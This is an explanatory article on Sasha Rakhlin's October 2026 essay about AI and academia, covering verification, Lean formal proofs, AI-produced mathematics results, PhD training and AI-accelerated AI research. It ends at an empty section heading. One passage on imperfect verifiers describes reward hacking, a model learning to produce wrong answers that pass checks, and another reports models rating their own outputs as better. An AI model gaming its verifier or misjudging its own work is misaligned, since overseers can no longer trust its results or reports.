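# Sasha Rakhlin's October 2026 essay on how AI is changing academia

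## The essay, its author and the argument in outline

In October 2026 Alexander (Sasha) Rakhlin, a theorist of machine learning and statistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an essay on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing academia. It focuses mainly on mathematics, statistics, machine learning and engineering, fields in which AI models can now do much of the work that once distinguished experts. The essay appeared on the website of MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, which Rakhlin directs. Koperniak (2026), who interviewed Rakhlin about the essay for MIT News on 8 October, describes it in *3 Questions* as a synthesis of recent discussions and readings. The account of his argument here is based on that interview.

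### Rakhlin and the center

Rakhlin received his PhD from MIT in 2006 under Tomaso Poggio and was then a postdoctoral researcher with Peter Bartlett at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Alexander Rakhlin* on Neurotree, an online family tree of academic mentors and students. He spent nine years in the statistics department of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. MIT LIDS's *Prof. Alexander (Sasha) Rakhlin to join MIT faculty* (2018) records his return to MIT in January 2018, with a post split between brain and cognitive sciences and the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society.

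Rakhlin works where machine learning, statistics and optimization meet, according to his research statement in MIT Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines' *Alexander (Sasha) Rakhlin*. Much of his work concerns online prediction, in which data arrive one item at a time and a learner has to predict each item before seeing it. Theorists usually score such a learner by its regret, which is its total error minus that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. MIT ILP, the institute's industrial liaison program, also lists work on benign overfitting, in which a model with more parameters than data points fits its training data exactly, noise included, and still predicts new data well. Research like this largely produces theorems and proofs, and Rakhlin says in the interview that AI is moving quickly in this kind of work.

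MIT announced his appointment as director on 3 August 2026. He succeeded Ankur Moitra, a mathematician and computer scientist who had held the post since 2021. MIT News' *Alexander Rakhlin named director of the MIT Statistics and Data Science Center* (2026) describes a center that links people who use statistics across the institute, with collaborations ranging from biology to nuclear fusion. Its Interdisciplinary Doctoral Program in Statistics takes students from departments including economics, political science, physics and engineering. Rakhlin was the program's first chair, and more than 75 of its students have successfully defended their dissertations. He has helped run doctoral training for years, which may explain why it takes up so much of the interview.

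### The occasion and the three questions

In 2025, the year before the essay came out, a model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the time of the interview, Rakhlin could point to a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He did not name it, but he very probably meant the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, since Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, was already discussing OpenAI's announcement of a solution on 12 September.

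Reactions were strong. In a lecture at Emory University, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham spoke of an "existential crisis" among mathematicians, with fear, dread and some excitement. Po-Ling Loh, a Cambridge statistician in Rakhlin's own field, wrote that AI had "driven a dagger through our scientific profession". She added that only three months earlier people had still been debating whether ChatGPT was good enough for research-level mathematics.

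Rakhlin's answers in the interview are drier than that, and mostly about matters that a department controls. Koperniak put three questions to him:

- What is changing in research, and why is it happening so quickly?
- How should departments rethink academic credit and graduate training?
- What should MIT and other universities build now?

The essay focuses on graduate research and education. Undergraduate teaching comes up mainly in Koperniak's introduction, which points readers to the committee report on AI and education from MIT (2026).

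### Verification, formal proof and agents

Rakhlin's explanation of the speed of AI depends on verification, which means finding out whether a result is right. A mathematician verifies a theorem by checking its proof. A programmer runs the code, a chemist does an experiment, and a journal editor sends the manuscript to expert reviewers. A verifier is whatever does this job, whether a program, a test, an experiment or a person.

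In the interview, Rakhlin names two properties of verification that matter, speed and reliability, and a verifier can easily have only one of them. Software tests run in seconds, but a faulty program will pass if no test exposes the fault. A large clinical trial is much more reliable, but it takes years and costs a great deal. Expert review tends to be slow and is less thorough than outsiders suppose, since a referee rarely checks every line of a sixty-page proof. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts disciplines in similar terms. In mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often as soon as a model has produced it, whereas tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative.

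Formal proofs come closest to having both properties at once. The author of an ordinary proof writes for human readers and skips the steps that an expert can fill in. The author of a formal proof writes in a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker, is built for this purpose. A proof in Lean that the order of addition does not matter takes one line:

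`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here cites a fact already in Lean's library. Lean accepts the line only if the proof establishes exactly that equation. If someone changed the right-hand side to b + b, Lean would reject the line with an error message. Research-level proofs run to thousands of lines, but Lean checks them in the same way. It cannot check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant, so somebody still has to read the statement carefully.

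An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter. MIT CSAIL, the institute's computer science and AI laboratory, uses a related term, agentic workflow, for software that combines several models and outside tools to handle a complicated task. An agent can use verification to correct its own work. Given a theorem to prove and a copy of Lean, it can write a proof, run the checker, read the error message, fix the faulty step and try again, hundreds of times, with no person involved. Developers can then use the record of accepted and rejected attempts to train the next model. An agent can make very few such attempts if it has to wait six months for a laboratory result.

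### Doctoral training and promotion in the United States

The rest of the argument is about how people become academics and keep their jobs. An American PhD in these fields usually takes five or six years. Students begin with courses and a qualifying exam. They join the research of a faculty adviser, who often picks their first problem, and gradually move on to problems of their own. At the end they write a dissertation, which in many departments is a set of papers with an introduction, and defend it before a committee. Most receive a stipend in return for teaching or research work.

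This is closer to an apprenticeship than to schooling, a comparison that Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* makes throughout. It describes expertise as the result of years of sustained work on a field's hardest problems, during which a student learns what matters and how to explain it to peers. The apprentices then become the next advisers, which is how a field reproduces itself. Students spend much of their time on calculations, code and approaches that fail. This work is formative when it builds the student's intuition and judgment, and Rakhlin said in the interview that it has long done so.

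After the PhD, many researchers spend a few years in temporary postdoctoral posts. Those who then become assistant professors have roughly six years to win tenure, which is a permanent appointment. If the university refuses, they normally have to leave. The university considers their publications, grants and teaching records, and letters from experts at other universities. Rakhlin's CV follows the standard pattern. He became an assistant professor at Pennsylvania in January 2009 and an associate professor with tenure in July 2015, nine years after his doctorate. A student who started a six-year PhD in autumn 2026 and then moved at the same pace would get tenure in about 2041.

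The people who decide at each of these stages have seldom watched the candidate work, so they infer ability from signals, which are observable products such as papers. A signal is informative only as long as a less able person would struggle to produce the same thing. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, notes that some academics see no value in universities beyond networking and costly signalling. Even someone who rejects that view can accept that a hiring committee with three hundred applications depends heavily on lists of publications.

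### The argument as five claims

Rakhlin did not number his points in the interview, but they form a chain.

1. The pace of AI progress in a discipline depends to a large extent on the speed and reliability of verification. Where both are high, AI systems can generate candidate results, learn from the outcomes and improve. Rakhlin calls this "a central factor", which leaves room for others.

2. Progress feeds on itself, and AI may soon surpass academics in much of what they do. AI research is itself a field with quick verification, so better models help to produce the next models. Rakhlin declines to treat abstraction, judgment or the formulation of problems as safe ground for people. His advice to universities is to plan on AI soon being "smarter than all of us" in many and possibly most aspects of intellectual work.

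3. A polished paper is becoming a weaker signal of individual expertise in a growing number of fields. Departments should therefore establish what a researcher contributed and takes intellectual responsibility for, which means answering for the correctness of a result and for the choices behind it, even if AI did substantial parts of the work. Rakhlin suggests that good questions, replication, synthesis, informative negative results and shared datasets may deserve more recognition than they get.

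4. Students who delegate routine work to AI can lose formative work, even as they take on more ambitious projects. Departments need to tell apart the drudgery that teaches nothing and the drudgery through which expertise develops. Students should learn to formulate problems, audit the output of models, reproduce results and defend their choices. Rakhlin adds that fundamentals may become more valuable, as the basis for using the tools well.

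5. Universities should act now. Departments "must begin now" to reconsider what they reward, and should spell out the new expectations in hiring, promotion and funding, including to current and incoming PhD students. Koperniak's third question carries the same urgency over to what universities should build.

The worries about papers and about training depend little on the forecast. If a model can already draft a competent paper, or do a calculation that a second-year student would have struggled with for a month, then committees and advisers have a problem even if AI stops improving.

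The forecast needs much more support. On its own, the point about verification implies uneven progress, with AI advancing quickly in mathematics and lagging where a single test takes a year. But the forecast covers most aspects of intellectual work, including many where results can't be verified quickly. In the interview, Rakhlin fills this gap with the compounding effect inside AI research. That requires models that improve on work that is easy to check to also get better at work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction or reading an ambiguous dataset. Whether they will is an empirical question, and this assumption is the weakest step in the argument.

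There is also some tension between the forecast and the advice. Rakhlin warns departments against defining valuable work as whatever AI cannot yet do, which fits the forecast because that definition would have to change with every new model. Yet he also wants departments to consider giving more credit for good questions and to teach students to formulate problems, and he thinks AI may come to do these things too. The advice therefore cannot rest on a lasting human advantage. Intellectual responsibility is a different reason for it. Somebody has to answer for a result, whether a person or AI produced it, and people who never learned to judge such results are badly placed to do so. It is harder to say how many researchers a university would need for that purpose, which matters especially to a student who hopes for tenure in 2041.

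## Why AI advances fastest in mathematics

In the interview with Koperniak, Rakhlin uses mathematics as an example of how quickly AI is moving, and he attributes the speed largely to verification. Mathematics is a good place to test this explanation because formal proof provides a verifier that few other disciplines can match, and because AI companies have published a long series of results since mid-2025.

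### The propose-and-verify loop

Rakhlin sums up in one sentence how AI systems use verification to improve. In practice the process has several steps.

1. A person or a program gives the model a problem, together with a test of what counts as a solution.
2. The model writes a candidate solution. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem usually takes a different route.
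3. The verifier accepts or rejects the candidate.
4. After a rejection the model tries again. After an acceptance the system keeps the candidate and discards the failures.
5. Developers train the model on the record of attempts. They adjust its parameters so that the kinds of steps that led to accepted candidates become more likely and the rest less likely, a method called reinforcement learning.
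6. The new model solves some problems that defeated the old one, and its successes on those harder problems go into the next round of training.

Keeping the accepted candidate helps with one problem, even if nobody retrains the model. Training on the record makes the model better at problems it has never seen. This training needs a few successes to start from, because developers have nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

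Lean suits this loop because a proof's author doesn't need to be trustworthy. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes to an MIT lecture, explains that a small trusted kernel makes the final decision on each proof, which can come from any source. Many systems also work outside Lean part of the time. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes systems that alternate between ordinary mathematical writing, where they can use insights from the literature, and formal proof, where the checker gives a strong signal of correctness. Jeremy Avigad directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which supports the adoption of such tools in the United States.

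### An example with a perfect verifier

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that the verifier never makes a mistake. A single attempt fails with probability 0.98. All of 200 attempts fail with probability 0.98^200, or about 0.018, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

The verifier makes the system nearly always right even though the model is nearly always wrong. Without it, the 200 candidates would still include about four correct proofs, but someone who chose one at random would be right only 2% of the time.

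Speed matters just as much. If 200 checks have to run one after another, they take three hours and twenty minutes at a minute each, and a century at six months each.

The chance of at least one success depends on the difficulty of the problem and on the number of attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |
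| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 63% |

More computing power allows more attempts, and training raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. In the bottom row of the table, a tenfold increase in that chance raises the probability of success within 200 attempts from 2% to 18%.

All the attempts come from one model with one training history, so they tend to fail together rather than independently. For example, a 2% average success rate over many theorems could mean that the model has a 4% chance per attempt on half of them and no chance on the other half, because their proofs need an idea that it never produces. Then 200 attempts will prove almost every theorem in the easier half and none in the harder half. The overall success rate is about 50%, far below the 98% calculated by assuming independence.

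Dependence between attempts can also help, because an agent that has read Lean's error message or another agent's notes has a better chance than one that starts from nothing. A different problem arises when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, because more attempts then lead to more false acceptances.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof came within a point of a gold medal. According to Avigad, four companies claimed gold-medal performance in the summer of 2025, two with formal proofs and two with ordinary written ones. By July 2026, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University considered the contest finished as a test. He said in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?*, a panel discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians, that he could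 get a perfect score from GPT-5.6 at the push of a button.

Two of the four companies reached this result without formal proofs, but Rakhlin's claim about verification covers more than Lean. A model can also learn from problems with a known numerical answer, which a program checks instantly, and may carry the skill over to written proofs.

AI systems next attempted research problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work, each of which they had already answered in an unpublished proof of about five pages. Avigad reports that the two commercial systems the mathematicians tested did poorly. When they invited AI developers to try, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten within about a week. Human experts judged the answers.

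In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. People checked this proof too. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

In the interview, Rakhlin is very probably alluding to OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on 8 September. The only other AI solution to a Millennium problem in autumn 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, appeared six weeks after he spoke.

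The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The company released a written proof and a formal one.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all six open Millennium problems, first with about 100 agents and eventually with as many as 10,000. The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Navier–Stokes part used about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments) and millions of dollars of computing. The Lean verification took another 17 hours.

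The run solved none of the other five problems, even though it had the same model and the same kind of verifier. Fast verification lets a system confirm that a proof is correct, but the model still has to find the proof.

It is also unclear whether the machine worked entirely alone. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was released. It concedes, however, that its models may have benefited from records of how the two mathematicians used its products, with identifying details removed.

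OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much broader, with 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress.

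Even a much lower success rate would be valuable. Kontorovich pointed out in July that 1,000 problems at a 1% success rate would give ten good papers a year, a fantastic career for a mathematician. OpenAI's model took three hours per result on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). At that speed, one model running around the clock would have needed about ninety days to produce 722 results, the same as the number of manuscripts.

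About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Xena is a blog run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for formal proof because the same sign error brought down all three, and about 55% of all the manuscripts lacked Lean code.

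Companies also used agents to formalize theorems that people had already proved. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry and whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

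The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann formulated it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the function's non-trivial zeros should lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

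Alpöge proved this with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. As recently as 12 August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

This result, the hardest of the year, still involved an expert who chose the direction of the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an annotated guide to the reactions, cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. By his own account, he started in an easier setting and then steered the work towards one where he might combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

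### Is verification the reason?

The record fits Rakhlin's explanation, but it also fits others. In *Universities Need to be Bolder* (2026), Hollis Robbins argues that the mathematical problems were already posed and ready for models to solve. In this view, AI advanced first in mathematics because the field had many precise open questions. Robbins doubts that models can find questions nobody has thought to ask.

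The two explanations are hard to separate within mathematics. People can't quickly check an answer unless the question is precise, so precise questions and fast verification usually occur together. Much of biomedicine would be a better test, because it has many precise questions but their answers are slow to check.

Money also speeds up progress in mathematics. Kontorovich said in July that AI companies value theorems because they make great marketing. A company that spends millions of dollars on a fluid equation will make faster progress than one that doesn't. But a famous theorem impresses customers because outsiders can confirm that the proof is right, so this explanation also depends on verification.

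Verification therefore deserves the prominence Rakhlin gives it, though the evidence doesn't show how much of AI's faster progress in mathematics it explains. The speed of verification in a discipline can also change. Formalizing a proof, for example, used to be slow. A team of volunteers spent almost two years on a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions before the company Math Inc. completed it with its agent Gauss, using the team's plan and groundwork.

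By November 2026 any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could attempt something similar. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how researchers can verify their own papers. AI has also sped up the checking of ordinary proofs. Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

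If AI speeds up checking and faster checking improves AI, then mathematics has a compounding process much like the one Rakhlin describes for AI research in the interview.

Some of Lean's strongest supporters are uneasy about the rush. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a coordinated effort could enormously expand mathematical discovery, but they fear that a hasty one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

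### What a checked proof leaves open

A formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended, and Buzzard gives a simple example:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and would only reject an attempt to prove it.

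The opposite error is more dangerous, because a faulty definition can make the statement trivially true, and a worthless proof will then pass every check.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk is very small. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main mathematical library describe the checks they made within a day of the release:

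- The formal statement was already in the library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The use of several checkers guards against faults in Lean itself, whose kernel had needed a repair earlier in the year.

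The statement of Axiom Math's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones by hand. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail. Still, anyone who reads that such a paper was "checked in Lean" needs to find out which statement was checked.

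A written proof can also differ from the formal proof that accompanies it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres describes, shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem stands, because Lean has checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who wants to learn how the singularity forms will read the written proof, which Lean has not checked.

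### Having a solution and understanding it

Rakhlin says in the interview that AI sharpens the distinction between obtaining a solution and understanding it. He takes understanding to mean knowing why the solution works, what generalizes and "what to ask next".

For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof is by induction: the formula holds for n = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Lean would accept this proof in a few lines.

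Another proof starts from a square of n by n dots and adds an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots to make the next larger square. Both proofs are correct, but the picture also suggests a new theorem. Adding layers to a cube in the same way should produce successive cubes, and it does: 1 + 7 = 8, and 1 + 7 + 19 = 27.

Lean accepts any valid proof, so a loop that rewards only acceptance gives a model no reason to look for a shorter or more revealing one. Avigad describes AI-generated formal proofs as verbose and narrowly focused on the task at hand. He thinks the formal proof of Viazovska's theorem had almost no value on its own, because nobody had doubted the result. The volunteers formalizing the theorem wanted to understand it better and to build a library that others could use.

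The Riemann hypothesis differs in that its truth was in doubt, so the check alone settled something important, though it did not explain much. Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read a page every five minutes for eight hours a day would need about seven years to finish.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Mathematicians already took many results on trust, since no researcher can personally verify all of them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean as a remedy. Lean makes such trust much safer, but it doesn't replace studying the proof.

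People have learned far more from some AI proofs than from others. About a week after the unit distance result, human mathematicians used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem, which concerns how sets of numbers grow under addition and multiplication. Kontorovich found this the most interesting part of the story. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts now understand the AI proof of that hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

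The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes generating and verifying a proof from digesting it, or making sense of it in human terms. According to Torres, Tao placed the Riemann proof among the least digested on 20 November.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They would not call an argument a "proof" if it gives people no understanding. Rakhlin's distinction requires only that a correct result can leave mathematicians unable to say what follows from it.

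His account of verification suggests that the gap opened because a computer can check a formal proof in hours, while there is no comparable test of whether an explanation is good. The closest thing in the record is the sum-product result, where other people used an idea from the unit distance proof to solve a different problem. Even that took about a week, and it was possible only because they could pick out the idea and reuse it. Nobody has yet done this with the Riemann proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

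## Where checking is slower: machine learning, statistics and engineering

Lean almost never accepts a false proof, and it can check millions of lines within hours. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and engineering mostly work with weaker verifiers. A benchmark score can rise for the wrong reason, a statistical test gives false alarms at a known rate, and an engineer's simulation leaves out part of the physics. The propose-and-verify loop can still run with these verifiers, but its output is much less trustworthy.

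### A verifier that makes mistakes

Take the model from the earlier example, in which 2% of candidates are right. Replace the perfect verifier with one that passes every right candidate but also 5% of the wrong ones. That sounds like a good test. Out of 1,000 candidates 20 are right, and all 20 pass. Of the 980 wrong ones, 49 pass as well. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

20 / (20 + 49) ≈ 0.29

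More attempts don't improve this figure. With 10,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 200 right ones and 490 wrong ones, the same proportion. A system that stops at the first accepted candidate will be wrong about seven times in ten.

The result depends on how often the model is right and on how often the verifier passes a wrong candidate. The table gives the share of accepted candidates that are right:

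| Candidates that are right | Verifier passes 5% of wrong ones | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The bottom row is the worrying one for research, because right answers to very hard problems are rare. A verifier that works well on routine problems will therefore accept more wrong answers than right ones.

A second verifier helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also passes 5% of wrong candidates, two or three of the 49 errors survive, and about 89% of the remaining candidates are right. Running the same tests twice doesn't help, because the same 49 errors pass again.

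Training can make matters worse, because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and in this example most of that is wrong. Suppose that after training 4% of candidates are right, twice as many as before, but the model has also learned to write wrong answers that look right, so 20% of wrong answers now pass. Out of 1,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 40 right ones and 192 wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 7% to 23%, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted candidates that are right has fallen from 29% to 17%. Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking.

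A slow verifier leaves the model with few attempts to learn from. Developers often substitute a quick test that approximates the slow one, which saves time but leads to more errors.

### Better models that help build better models

In the interview with Koperniak, Rakhlin says that better models can help build the next ones in "a compounding process". Machine learning suits the loop fairly well. A researcher can try a new training method on a small model overnight and see whether the score goes up, but this is an imperfect test of whether the method will help a model thousands of times larger. Confirming that takes an expensive training run that can last for months.

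AI can speed up research without the gains compounding. Suppose a company needs 12 months for each new model, and AI cuts this to 9.6 months for every model after the first. Five models then take about 50 months rather than 60. If each new model instead shortens the work on the next one by a fifth, the intervals are 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months, and the five models take about 40 months. The pace keeps rising only in the second case, which is the one Rakhlin's claim requires.

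Agents can also save only so much time by speeding up part of the work. If they do half of it ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole takes 55% of the original time. Even if they did their half instantly, the whole would still take 50%. For progress to keep compounding, agents have to take over more and more of the process, including the parts that are slow to check.

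OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to agents, grouped by how long a person would need. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

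These are large increases for seven months, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over that period. That change could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose that agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones. If the routine share of delegated tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The figures could also understate the improvement if the tasks got harder. OpenAI wrote in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Giving the March and October agents the same tasks would show how much they improved.

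Success also varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of checking doesn't explain this contrast. Engineers can run inference code, test its output and time it, so inference should be a favourable case. Evidently some work that is quick to check is still too hard for the agents. This doesn't refute Rakhlin, whose claim in the interview concerns the pace of progress in a field rather than the level at a given moment, but it does show that the two are only loosely connected.

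Other figures measure activity. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI points out that running time reveals little about the quality of the output, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas they were asked about behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. If that account is right, one generation of AI contributed ideas as well as labour to the next, which is close to what Rakhlin describes. But the account rests on the recollections of people inside the company, and nobody has measured how valuable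 those insights were.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…*). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

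The October statement deserves more weight because it refers to a measured index and is the less flattering of the two for a company that sells AI. Both statements could still be true. Progress may get harder as the easy improvements run out, and AI assistance may keep the index rising at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed. We therefore can't tell from a steady rise in the index how much of the work AI did.

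Anthropic measured the share of its research and development that Claude led, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The rise suggests that agents are spreading to more of the process, which addresses the limit described above. But the index depends partly on ratings that Claude itself generated, and it is doubtful that models judge their own work well. In the essay *Thoughts on AI in academia*, a researcher in statistical genetics describes giving nine projects to both Codex and Claude, then asking each model in a new session which output was better. Codex chose its own output for seven of the nine projects and Claude chose its own for eight, so for most of the projects they can't both have been right.

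### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR, which evaluates AI models, made a more independent attempt to measure the effect at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

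The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Growth has fairly clearly sped up, but it is uncertain by how much.

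Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. They guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If so, on the central estimate, AI added about 0.7 to a historical rate of 1, and other causes added about 0.2. The researchers also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

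Outsiders can't check this reasoning in full. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. There was also no control group, since there was no identical company working without AI over the same months.

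A more basic limitation is that most of the benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with clear answers, the kind of work on which Rakhlin's explanation predicts fast progress. METR's finding therefore can't show whether models are improving equally fast at choosing a research direction. From METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder. Once two models both solve nearly every task in a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart, and somebody has to write harder tasks and establish the answers.

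### Inventing a method and finishing a study

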